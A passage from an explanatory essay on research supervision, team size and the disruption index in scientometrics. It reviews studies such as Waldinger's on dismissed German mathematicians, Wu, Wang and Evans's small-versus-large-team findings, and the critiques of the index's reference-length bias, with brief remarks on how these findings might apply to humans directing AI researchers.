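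If the problem is a lack of attention, other people can supply some of it. The family tree records only formal mentors, so it misses informal help, such as from a postdoc in the same lab. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring fields and found that those with several PhD supervisors went on to supervise more PhD students than those with one. Having supervisors with very different expertise raised both the chance of later supervising many students and the chance of supervising none. NERDS, the Copenhagen research group Sinatra belonged to when she co-wrote the 2022 version, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who aren't too busy.

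Close supervision may help trainees learn but hold them back later. In *Exaptation*, trainees who kept writing papers with their mentor as they became independent had less impact, while those who worked with the mentor's former collaborators had more.

### Losing a supervisor or a leader

Events that remove supervisors for reasons unrelated to their students come closer to an experiment. After the Nazi government took power in 1933, it dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) used these dismissals to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. The government dismissed 41 of the 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, about 18%, but those 41 had produced 47% of the profession's citation-weighted publications. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors, while Hamburg,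 Munich and more than a dozen other departments lost none.

Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This removes lasting differences between departments, although it assumes that their students would otherwise have followed similar trends. Most of those dismissed emigrated at once, so they could hardly go on supervising unofficially. He measured the quality of a department by its professors' average citations. Waldinger found that raising this by one standard deviation (roughly the step from an average department to one better than five in six) had these effects:

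| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large and hard to explain by good students choosing good departments. But students in the worst-hit departments lost lecturers, seminars and the people who would have recommended them, as well as supervisors. Times Higher Education reports that students of highly cited professors suffered most, which suggests that losing the supervisor was a large part of the harm. That finding is about how often professors were cited, not how many students they had, although the magazine summed up the study as showing that "big is beautiful" in PhD supervision.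 Waldinger's estimates therefore show that it matters who supervises a student, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when more students share a supervisor.

Established scientists seem to depend on their co-authors rather than their department. *Peer Effects in Science* uses the same dismissals to study professors and finds that the quality of their co-authors affected their output, wherever those co-authors worked, but the quality of their local department didn't.

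*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found the same dependence on co-authors by studying 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. The study followed the stars' co-authors on medical school faculties, 5,267 star and co-author pairs in all, and compared them with similar co-authors of stars who hadn't died. After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover.

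Azoulay and colleagues conclude from the pattern of losses that the stars had been a source of ideas for their co-authors. Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost more than others, and so did the co-authors of the most-cited stars. Co-authors of stars with good connections to the NIH lost no more than others, and neither did the stars' former trainees, so the loss of patronage doesn't explain the fall. Recent and close collaborators lost only slightly more, a difference that could be chance, so losing help on current projects wasn't the main cause either.

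A loss of 5% to 8% is small for one person, but each star had about 47 such co-authors. If the loss was similar for all of them, it added up to the output of two to four average co-authors, on top of the star's own, though this sum counts some losses twice because some co-authors wrote papers together. This is what one would expect if ideas, unlike corrections, can be shared among many people with little extra effort. However, the study covers only faculty members, and Azoulay and colleagues say that it measures effects between labs, not mentorship, so it provides no evidence about the students in the star's own lab.

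A leader's ideas may also keep other ideas out. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They defined each subfield by the content of its papers and compared it with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After the death, the star's collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. Most of these newcomers came from other fields. They built on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

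Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging an eminent scientist was enough to deter outsiders, since most of the new entry came in fields that had lost an especially accomplished one. The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, though entry was weaker where a star's close collaborators were still in positions to control funding or publication. A strong lead can therefore make the people nearby more productive and still narrow what the field as a whole tries. The narrowing comes from the choice of problems, which takes so little of a lead's time that one person can do it for many others.

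### Careers and the quality of the work

Most of these results concern trainees' later careers. Survival, professorships and numbers of later trainees depend on a job market with fewer posts than candidates, and on people being able to leave. AI researchers have no clear counterpart to these, so the lower survival of trainees from big groups can't be used to predict what happens when one person directs a thousand AI researchers. The teaching of judgement doesn't carry over directly either. A PI has to teach each student anew, and the student takes the lesson to the next job. Whether an AI researcher retains a correction depends on whether and how its developers store it or train on it. If they do, one correction might reach every copy at once.

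A human lead's ideas and judgement could raise the quality of what AI researchers produce, and the ideas could do so for many of them at once. This is an analogy from two studies of human researchers. Waldinger's data include dissertations that students wrote under supervision, and *Superstar Extinction* adjusts co-authors' output for quality. Both were better when people had access to better researchers. But the studies compare better leads with worse ones, or a lead's presence with absence, and neither varied how many people shared one lead.

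The nearest evidence so far on what happens when a supervisor's attention is shared comes from Cook and colleagues' study of British labs, where citations per paper didn't fall as groups grew. Citations may overstate the quality of large labs' work, since well-known PIs get cited more. Alternatively, quality may have held up because postdocs caught mistakes that the PI no longer had time to find. If so, the number of AI researchers a human could lead would depend less on the lead's own hours than on whether something else could check the researchers' work as reliably as a good postdoc checks a student's.

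## Disruption, and the finding that small teams disrupt while large teams develop

Citations per paper held up as British labs grew, but citation counts don't show whether a paper opened a new line of work or refined an existing one. A common way to measure this is the disruption index, D, which depends on what later authors cite alongside the paper. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, trace it to the sociologists Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who in 2017 wanted to separate patents that reinforce existing technology from patents that make it obsolete. Wu and colleagues were the first to apply the index to scientific papers, comparing small author teams with large ones.

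### How the index works

To score a paper, called the focal paper, one sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references. B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper. Then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it together with its references, and 120 cite only its references, D is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. D would be 1 if every later paper cited the focal paper alone, and −1 if every one cited it together with its references. Papers with a D above zero count as disruptive, and those below zero as developmental. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Wu compares a disruptive paper to the moon in an eclipse, because it covers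 the idea it grew out of and draws later attention to itself.

D is the product of a balance and a share. Of the 80 papers that cite the focal paper, 60 cite none of its references and 20 cite at least one, so the balance is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. The share is 0.4, because those 80 papers are 40% of the 200 that cite the focal paper or any of its references. D is therefore 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The balance determines D's sign, and the share pulls D towards zero when most of the papers counted cite only the references.

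| F | B | R | Citations to the focal paper | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,120 | 80 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 60 | 120 | 80 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,120 | 80 | −0.03 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

R lowers a disruptive paper's score when its predecessors are famous, as intended. But it also raises a developmental paper's score, from −0.2 to −0.03 in the table, so a paper that extends a famous result looks less developmental than one that extends an obscure result. Leibel and Bornmann consider this inconsistency a significant threat to the index's validity.

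Most scores are tiny. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, analysed 41 million articles and found that a D above 0.02 put a paper in the top 5%, so the 0.2 in the worked case would be very high.

### Two physics papers

Wu and colleagues illustrate the index with two famous papers. In 1987, Per Bak and colleagues proposed self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift by themselves into a state in which a small disturbance can set off a change of any size. In 1995, Davis and colleagues made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which extremely cold atoms behave as one, from sodium atoms. Physicists had predicted such condensates about seventy years earlier, and the sodium condensate was more than a hundred times larger than one another group had made from rubidium shortly before.

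Google Scholar lists more than 8,000 citations for each paper. Most later papers that cite Bak's paper don't cite the work it references, whereas papers that cite Davis's almost always cite its references too. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021) gives Bak's paper a D of 0.86, in the top 1% of all papers, and Davis's paper a D of −0.58, in the bottom 3%. The exact values depend on the database and how it records references. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) gives −0.55 for Davis's paper.

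For the published study, Wu and colleagues checked D against scientists' opinions. They asked 20 researchers at ten institutions in five countries to name papers that had disrupted their field and papers that had consolidated it, using the two physics papers as examples. Li and colleagues have since reanalysed the answers, which covered 190 papers. The disruptive papers had an average D of 0.21 and the consolidating ones −0.011. In a random pair with one paper from each list, the disruptive paper would have the higher D about 83% of the time. That is good agreement, but people name papers they remember, so the survey tests D on well-known work and doesn't establish that a small difference in D between two ordinary papers means anything.

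### Disruption, impact, quality and novelty

Disruption differs from citation impact because D does not measure how many citations a paper has. A paper with 80 citations and one with eight can both score 0.2, as in the table. Funk and Owen-Smith also proposed a version of the index that gives more weight to inventions with more citations, but it has been little used. Leibel and Bornmann describe a scheme by Wei and colleagues that keeps D and citations separate and places each paper on a grid. A paper can be disruptive or developmental, and highly cited or little cited, though most papers are developmental and little cited.

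Work with a negative score can also be important. Wolfgang Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics for the work in the Davis paper. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.96, and David Baltimore's 1970 paper showing that genetic information can pass from RNA to DNA has a D of −0.47, but both reported work that won a Nobel Prize. Baltimore's discovery was one step from what biologists already knew, and a competitor published the same result in the same issue of the journal.

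Nobel papers score highly on average. According to Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist*, the published study put them among the 2% most disruptive. But Lin, Yang and Wu found that 107 of 511 prize-winning papers, or 21%, had a negative D. Compared with ordinary papers, Nobel papers were more than ten times as common among the highly disruptive and three to six times as common among the strongly developmental, and they were scarce where D was near zero. The size of D therefore seems to be a better sign of important work than whether D is positive. Owen-Smith told The Scientist that science needs both big teams to strengthen existing ideas and small teams to do riskier work. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the link between D and innovation altogether and argues that even a D of 1 might reflect only a change in what people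 cite.

Novelty usually refers to what goes into a paper. One standard measure is how rarely the journals in a paper's reference list appear together in other reference lists, so a paper that cites both a sociology journal and a physics journal would score as novel. Anyone can calculate this on the day of publication, whereas D depends on what other people cite for years afterwards. For that reason, among others, *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) treats D as a measure of impact.

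Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers had seven references, including works by Gödel, Church and Hilbert that any young logician would have cited. It ranks as conventional on the journal measure, but its D is 0.71 because it replaced an existing way of thinking about logic with one based on machines. Li and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an imaginary device that is both a microwave oven and a television, which would be a new combination but would not replace either appliance.

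The two main studies conflict on whether novel papers tend to be disruptive, even though Lin and Wu co-wrote both. In the 2021 study by Lin and colleagues, 61% of highly novel papers were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional ones, although the overall correlation was very weak, at 0.05. In the 2025 study, D fell as novelty rose, in every broad field, period and team size. Different definitions of novelty may explain some of the conflict. The 2021 study counted a paper as highly novel if even its typical pair of journals was unusual, which was true of only 2.3% of papers, while the 2025 study scored papers by their most unusual pairs.

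Li and colleagues also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article. Later versions that were more novel tended to be less disruptive. This rules out differences between scientists as the explanation, but revision often adds references, and critics argue that a longer reference list lowers D by itself. In one of the paper's examples, the list grew from 11 references to 47.

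Novelty and disruption change differently with team size. In the 2017 preprint, novelty in the journal sense rose with the number of authors up to about eight, then fell sharply, and at 20 authors it was about a third of the level for solo authors. Disruption was highest for solo authors and fell as teams grew. A team of five would therefore probably combine more distant sources than a solo author, but be less likely to write a paper that displaced those sources.

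### What Wu, Wang and Evans found

The published version appeared in *Nature* in February 2019 as *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. It covers 44 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million GitHub software projects from 1954 to 2014, more than 65 million works in total. The preprint uses the same three sources, with almost the same counts, and gives more detail on some of the methods.

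Team size here means the number of authors on a paper, inventors on a patent or core contributors to a software project, not the size of a lab. Software projects don't have reference lists, so Wu and colleagues treated one project as citing another if a core member had copied the other's code while working on it.

As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. These are falls in rank, and the changes in D itself are much smaller because so many scores lie close to zero. Citations rose modestly over the same range. The software result is weaker than it looks because, in the preprint, only 26,900 projects had the links needed to calculate a score, and 69% of those had a D of exactly 1, so the index could hardly distinguish between projects.

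The contrast is sharper at the extremes. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a hit (a paper in the top 5% for citations), but 72% more likely to write a paper in the top 5% for disruption. Teams of ten were 50% more likely to write a hit, but their papers were rarely among the most disruptive. Most solo papers were not among the most disruptive either. If eight in every hundred solo papers reached the top 5% for disruption, between four and five in every hundred five-author papers would too.

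The gap was also wider among papers with more citations, and the most cited papers were the most disruptive when small teams wrote them and the most developmental when large teams did. Even among review articles, which summarise other people's findings and generally have low scores, D was higher when fewer people wrote them.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work, while large teams cited recent work that already had many citations. For articles published in 2010, the preprint fits the average age of references as proportional to team size raised to the power −0.07, so a ten-author paper would cite work about 15% younger than a solo author would. Wu and colleagues argue that ignorance of older work can't explain this steady but not large difference, since ten people together should know at least as much of that work as one person.

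Small teams' papers were recognized later. The preprint measures this with the "sleeping beauty" index, which is high for a paper that goes uncited for years and then gets a burst of citations, zero for one cited steadily, and negative for one whose citations come early. Papers by one or two authors averaged four times the score of papers by ten.

D takes time to settle. In the 2021 study by Lin and colleagues, papers from 1970 typically needed ten years to reach 80% of their final D. Watson and Crick's paper had a D of 0.2 in 1953, nearly 0.8 ten years later and 0.96 by 2018. The D of Baltimore's paper fell to −0.45 within five years and has hardly moved since. D changes partly because later authors cite a paper's predecessors less as those predecessors age.

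Five years after publication, at every team size, developmental papers were more likely than disruptive ones to be in the top 1% for citations and less likely to be in the bottom 10%. The correlation between disruption and citations, negative at first, became positive when citations were counted over more than ten years. Anyone who judges a team's work after three or five years will therefore tend to undervalue disruptive papers, whatever the team's size.

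### How far the result holds

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, list thirteen checks in the published paper, and the decline in disruption with team size held in all of them. Some checks analyze papers separately by citation level, discipline, decade, journal or the length of time over which citations are counted. Others exclude self-citations, which made up about 10% of the total, or replace D with alternative definitions. In the preprint, disruption fell with team size in 86% of the journals and in 91% of those with more than 3,000 articles. Checking each decade separately matters because teams have grown over time while average disruption has fallen, so pooling the decades could by itself have produced a link between the two.

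The list omits the number of references in a paper. Larger teams cite more works, and *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that this difference alone produces the small-team advantage.

Wu and colleagues compared scientists with themselves using 88,863 scholars with Google Scholar profiles, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained. Across all these scholars' papers, each extra author went with a D lower by 0.00027. The difference was 0.00018 when they compared each scholar's papers only with one another, and 0.00017 when they also allowed for topic. On this last estimate, moving from a team of two to a team of twelve would lower a scientist's D by less than 0.002. That is small even beside the 0.02 that separates the top 5% of papers from the rest, but so many papers have almost the same score that a small shift can change a paper's rank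 a good deal.

The exact share comes from the preprint. The published version ran the same kind of comparison on a database of 38 million authors and again found a decline. The Japan Times (2019) also reports that the same person's work was more disruptive in smaller teams.

The result for patents reverses depending on whose citations are counted. Inventors cite earlier patents when they apply, and patent examiners then add others. Disruption fell as teams grew when measured with the applicants' citations, but rose when measured with the examiners'. Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' citations, on the grounds that examiners list technologies that an invention competes with rather than those it builds on. That choice is reasonable, since D is supposed to measure what happens to a work's sources.

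Disruption fell with team size in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, whose researchers publish mainly at conferences. Wu and colleagues' database, the Web of Science, covered only journal articles, and they think the missing proceedings explain the exceptions. This is plausible because, if the focal paper builds on a conference paper that the database lacks, later papers that cite both appear to cite only the focal paper, which raises F and lowers B. But it is a conjecture, and the true pattern in those fields could differ from that in other disciplines.

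AI research is published mostly at conferences. Li and colleagues couldn't give a novelty score to "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture of current language models, because it cites mainly conference proceedings. The finding about small and large teams is therefore least secure in the field closest to the work that a human lead of AI researchers would direct. The GitHub data, which cover software projects, do show disruption declining as teams grow, but they are weak support because so many projects tie at the maximum score.

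Wu and colleagues looked at articles from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from several large government agencies, and found that small teams with this funding developed existing ideas as much as large teams did. According to a supplementary figure in the preprint, these small teams were even less disruptive than larger teams with the same funders, and much less disruptive than unfunded teams publishing in the same journals in the same years. In Times Higher Education's *Small research teams produce ‘riskier, more disruptive science’*, Evans calls this the biggest surprise of the study and suspects that reviewers don't value risk.

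Another reason may be that applicants propose safer projects because they expect cautious reviewers, or that teams feel bound to carry out the plan they promised even after something more interesting turns up. The citation data also end in 2014, so these papers had only two to six years to collect citations, and disruptive papers often need ten. A real difference between small and large funded teams could therefore have stayed hidden. The short period is less likely to explain the gap between funded and unfunded papers, because both had the same few years.

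### Why large teams might develop more than they disrupt

Wu and colleagues offer several explanations, but their data don't measure any of them directly. One is that small teams have less to lose. Evans said in Physics World that small teams can't compete with large ones at building on previous work, which pushes them towards ideas that don't fit current trends. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that a small team risks less by taking a chance because less money and fewer careers depend on the outcome. He added that it's unclear whether small teams start with more unusual ideas or just find it easier to change course when they find something unexpected.

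Large teams also need steady money. A group with fifty salaries to pay has to win its next grant on time, and a project that extends a recent success is easier to defend to a review panel than one that may produce nothing for five years. Small teams with grants were less disruptive than small teams without them, so size alone doesn't explain the caution, and obligations to a funder may matter more than the number of people. But funders may also pick cautious projects in the first place, in which case the money didn't change how anyone worked.

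Another explanation is conformity. Wu and colleagues cite experiments and observational studies in which people in large groups came up with fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned, rejected outside views more often and tended to cancel out one another's opinions. Evans says in The Conversation that a large federation of people has to find a common denominator to agree on, which is "yesterday's hits". Steve Kozlowski, an organisational psychologist, puts more weight on coordination. He thinks the members of a small, committed group can keep working at a problem until they solve it, while a very large group struggles to act together, especially when its members come from disciplines with different assumptions. A count of ten authors can't show whether one person directed the other nine or all ten worked as equals. The L ratio, the share of authors in leading roles, measures that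 difference.

Large teams' tendency to build on recent, popular work might explain both their low disruption scores and their early citations. A paper that extends last year's big result has readers already working on the topic, who cite it at once. But the explanation of the scores is partly circular, because building on popular work itself tends to lower D. If a team builds on a paper with 5,000 citations, many of the papers citing that source count towards R, and later papers on the topic will probably cite both the source and the new paper, which adds to B. D will then usually be near zero or negative, whatever the team contributed. Citing popular work therefore helps explain how large teams get low scores, but not why they choose such work.

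Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute offers an alternative explanation in which team size has no causal effect. An unconventional idea starts with a few people, and if it survives early scrutiny, it attracts money and more scientists. Small teams would then be disruptive because they work on ideas early, and large teams would be developmental because they work on ideas that have already succeeded. This fits Wu and colleagues' own finding that successful small-team research becomes the basis for later successes by large teams.

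The detection of gravitational waves shows how the two accounts differ. More than 1,000 people signed the paper, which tested a prediction Einstein had made a century before, and Evans says it "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history". If large teams are cautious because they are large, a smaller team might have looked for something stranger. If Galesic is right, the question was already a century old and needed an enormous instrument, so a smaller team would have failed to answer it. Comparing the same scientists' work in small and large teams doesn't settle the matter, because the question may still determine the size of the team. Separating the explanations would require giving similar questions, at the same stage, to teams of different sizes.

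## The dispute over whether the team-size effect is real

Critics think that much of the apparent tendency of large teams to develop existing ideas comes from the way D counts citations. Average D clearly falls as team size grows, and even Huang and Xie, who reject the small-team advantage altogether, find this in their own data. The dispute is over whether D would still fall if large and small teams cited equally many works. It has run since 2023, and two preprints from October 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

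### How a longer reference list lowers D

A later paper counts against a focal paper if it cites both that paper and any of its references, so each extra reference gives later papers another way to count against it. In the earlier example, F = 60, B = 20 and R = 120, which gives a D of 0.2. Suppose the focal paper had reported the same result but cited more earlier work. Ten of the 60 papers in F also cite one of the added references, so they move to B. Another 200 papers cite an added reference but not the focal paper, so they join R. F is now 50, B is 30 and R is 320, so D falls to (50 − 30)/400, or 0.05.

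Here the two changes lower the score equally, because the move from F to B halves the balance, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the growth of R halves the share, from 0.4 to 0.2. For a developmental paper, they would partly cancel, because a larger R raises a negative score toward zero.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, pointed out that reference lists have grown along with teams. The average article cited 9 works in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Scientists also publish more papers every year, so the total number of citations grows by about 5% a year, which they call citation inflation. A study of team size that ignores the length of reference lists could attribute a fall in D to large teams when longer lists caused it.

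A regression on 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, each with one to ten authors, controlled for publication year and the numbers of references and citations. The disruption index D, based on the first five years of citations, rose by about 0.01 as the number of authors went from one to ten. It fell by about 0.06 as the number of references went from five to fifty. A D of 0.02 is enough to reach the top 5% of papers, so the change with team size is small and the change with references is large.

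In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) analysed 7.8 million articles from the thousand journals that published the most articles between 1995 and 2015. They scored each article's disruption relative to others from the same journal and year, and left out those with fewer than ten references, which are often editorials or incomplete records. The estimated effect of team size was negative for smaller teams and turned positive at eight authors. But the difference between teams of two and 25 was only 0.09 of a standard deviation, which they regard as noise.

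Two tests support the claim that longer reference lists shrink D. Petersen and colleagues simulated citation networks in which no paper was more original than any other. Average D fell as reference lists grew, and rose again when they froze the lists at 34 references. They also compared 18,644 articles that the journal PNAS published between 2011 and 2015. Those in a longer, online-only format cited an average of 57 works, compared with 41 for the others, though the two groups had similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles' D scores were closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole gap.

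The PNAS test used the absolute value of D, so it is good evidence that long reference lists compress scores, but not that they turn disruptive papers into developmental ones. Authors also chose the format, so the two sets of articles may differ in other ways.

### The length of the citation window

Petersen and colleagues counted only five years of citations. Lin, Li and Wu argue that this produced the positive team-size effect, because small teams' papers tend to gain recognition late. They applied the same model and selection rules to almost 2 million papers from the same database, published in six different years between 1995 and 2019, and counted citations up to 2020. With five years of citations, they reproduced the positive effect. It turned negative at ten years and was clearly negative at 20 and 25 years. These regressions held reference count constant, so long reference lists alone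 couldn't explain the result.

Papers with longer windows were also older, so the change might have come from the year of publication. To check, Lin, Li and Wu scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 with both a five-year and a twenty-year window, and the sign changed again. This is much better evidence than the comparison between cohorts because only the length of the window differs.

The window matters less in other data. In Huang and Xie's sample of papers from before 1990, the uncorrected D fell as team size grew at every window, including two years and thirty. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, found that longer windows moved the estimate slightly in the positive direction, the opposite of what Lin, Li and Wu report.

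### Running every combination of choices

Leibel and Bornmann investigated which decisions had caused the disagreement. Of 8.6 million papers from 2000 to 2005, they kept the 187,103 whose complete reference lists were in their database, and further exclusions reduced these to 108,322. They then ran the analysis with all 320 combinations of the choices that separated the two camps, such as the citation window, the control variables and whether to compare authors only with themselves. They also varied how many references a later paper must share with the focal paper to count towards B.

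With each extra author, D fell by 0.024 standard deviations in Wu and colleagues' model and rose by 0.006 in Petersen and colleagues' model. Both models used the same papers, so the choice of method alone could reverse the result. Across the 320 models, the effect was significantly negative in 222, significantly positive in 38 and not significant in 60.

| Choice | Change in the estimated effect of one extra author (standard deviations) |
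|---|---|
| Compare each author's papers only with one another | −0.0075 |
| Hold citation count constant | +0.0049 |
| Hold reference count constant | +0.0013 |
| Count citations up to 2023 instead of for five years | +0.0017 |
| Count a later paper in B only if it shares five references, not one | +0.0077 |

The two camps argue mostly about reference count and the citation window, but these mattered least. That may be partly because Leibel and Bornmann excluded papers with fewer than ten references. In Huang and Xie's data, D drops fastest with added references when the reference list is short, so excluding papers with short lists would leave little variation in D for reference count to explain.

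Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they thought poorly justified, which were those that didn't compare authors with themselves, ignored citation counts or used a five-year window. Of the 60 that remained, 58 showed a significant negative effect and none a significant positive one. The average was a fall of 0.0091 standard deviations per additional author, so a team of seven would score about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, whereas the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was 30% of a standard deviation. One of the 60, which used the standard D and a ten-year window, showed practically no effect. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of science.

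Leibel and Bornmann's choice of controls is debatable. They control for citation count as a source of bias, but citations come after publication and can't influence how many people wrote the paper. If a larger team attracts more citations, holding citations constant removes part of the effect of team size. They couldn't decide whether to control for reference count, so they left it out of half of their 60 models.

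The central question in the dispute is whether to hold the length of the reference list constant when comparing small and large teams. A large team may have a long list simply because each member adds their own papers, in which case a fair comparison should hold length constant. But people with a radical idea may have little earlier work to cite. Hirsch's 2005 paper introducing the h-index, a widely used measure of a scientist's citations, had only six references. If small teams cite less because they start something new, holding length constant hides part of the difference the comparison is meant to measure. A regression can't show which explanation is correct.

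The estimate also comes mainly from biology and medicine, which supplied 81% of the papers. Leibel and Bornmann say their standard errors are too small because a paper with several authors appears several times in the data. They assume that D is valid, so their results concern the size of the effect on D, not whether D measures disruption.

### Equalizing the reference lists

Huang and Xie analysed 47 million works from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Each work was published before 2020 and had at least five references and one citation. Their main comparisons used existing D scores from a dataset whose compilers include some of Wu's co-authors, so a difference in how D was calculated doesn't explain the dispute. Average D fell steeply as reference lists grew longer, turned negative at about 11 references, reached its lowest point at about 30 and then stayed near zero. The curve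 was similar in shape for every team size.

They also shuffled the citations so that each work kept almost the same numbers of references and citations but cited random works. About 85% of the fall in D remained, even though random citations can't show which works displaced others. However, average D didn't turn negative in the shuffled network, because hardly any later paper cited both a work and one of its references. The fall in D with longer reference lists is therefore largely mechanical, but the sign of D depends on more than the numbers of references and citations.

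To test the team-size effect, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until their reference lists matched those of solo papers in length, then recalculated D. Before the deletion, D had fallen with team size, but afterward it rose with team size at every window from two to thirty years.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because they deleted references only from the larger teams' papers, and deletion itself raises D. Suppose a focal paper has 100 citations and ten references, one of which is a landmark. Eighty of the 100 citing papers also cite the landmark, and 100 other papers cite the landmark alone. Each of the nine minor references is cited by five papers that also cite the focal paper and the landmark, and by five that cite it alone, with no overlap between the papers citing different minor references. Then F is 20, B is 80 and R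 is 145, and D is about −0.24.

If five of the ten references are deleted at random, the landmark survives half the time, and D is then about −0.27. The other half of the time the landmark is deleted, and D rises to +0.40 because most of the citing papers no longer share a reference with the focal paper. The average is about +0.06, so a clearly developmental paper now scores as slightly disruptive. Random deletion probably overcorrects, because an author who wanted only five references would almost certainly have kept the landmark. Huang and Xie warn that random deletion changes which predecessors a paper has as well as how many, and they call it a diagnostic rather than a causal estimate.

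The premise that larger teams cite more is also too simple. Huang and Xie estimate that, with the decade held constant, each extra author is associated with about half a reference more. But their figures show that solo papers had the longest reference lists on average in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. In the 1980s, solo papers averaged 24.7 references, and no larger team size averaged more than 22.6. These averages can mislead, though, because solo papers also include more very short lists, which is where D is highest.

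### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's other remedy is a new measure, the one-reference disruption index or 1D. For each reference r, it sorts later papers as D does, but as if r were the only reference:

1D(r) = (F(r) − B(r)) / (F(r) + B(r) + R(r))

F(r) is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, B(r) is the number that cite both, and R(r) is the number that cite only r. The focal paper's 1D is the average score across its references, so a longer reference list adds more scores to the average instead of enlarging a single pool of citing papers. To save computing time, Huang and Xie estimated each average from 30 random draws.

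Mean 1D rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. This rise with team size appeared in all four broad fields examined and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Its size is unclear because a caption in the supplement gives it as 0.019 instead of 0.06. The standard deviation of 1D across papers is about 0.15, so the effect is either about 0.4 or about 0.13 standard deviations. Both are larger than Leibel and Bornmann's effect on D, and in the opposite direction.

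The analysis leaves out uncited papers, which make up about 39% of solo papers and 15% of those with ten or more authors. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive, since larger teams may have better equipment or choose different topics.

### What prizes can validate

Huang and Xie tested both measures on six lists of work that experts had recognized. For each list they calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen paper from the list scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. Guessing would give 0.5.

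| List | Papers tested | AUC of D | AUC of 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science conferences) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

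The gap is very large, and it rules out D as a general detector of important work. But prizes reward importance, and important work can develop what came before, so even a perfect measure of disruption should score some prize papers low. An AUC of 0.26 for *Science*'s breakthroughs would show that D fails if those papers had displaced their predecessors, but it would be the right result if most of them had completed an active line of research.

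1D may do well on these lists mainly because prize papers are highly cited. Suppose a focal paper has 100 citations and one of its references has ten. Even if all ten papers that cite the reference also cite the focal paper, 1D(r) is (90 − 10)/100, or +0.8. If the focal paper has four citations and the reference has 100, 1D(r) must lie between −0.04 and +0.04. A paper with far more citations than its references therefore scores close to 1 almost regardless of whether it displaced them.

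Huang and Xie found that reference count alone could not pick out the prize papers (AUCs between 0.31 and 0.65). Citation count would be a more informative comparison. It also matters for the team-size effect, because larger teams' papers get more citations, which could raise their 1D without any difference in disruption.

They also note that Nobel papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for ordinary papers from the same fields and decades. A few huge collaborations could inflate the Nobel average, since one paper with a thousand authors would add about two to the mean of 468 papers. Even if the typical Nobel team is larger than normal, this again links team size to importance, not specifically to disruption.

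A more direct test would use papers that experts have classed as disruptive or consolidating, as in Wu and colleagues' survey. D agreed well with the experts' judgements, but neither October preprint applies 1D to those papers.

### The reply

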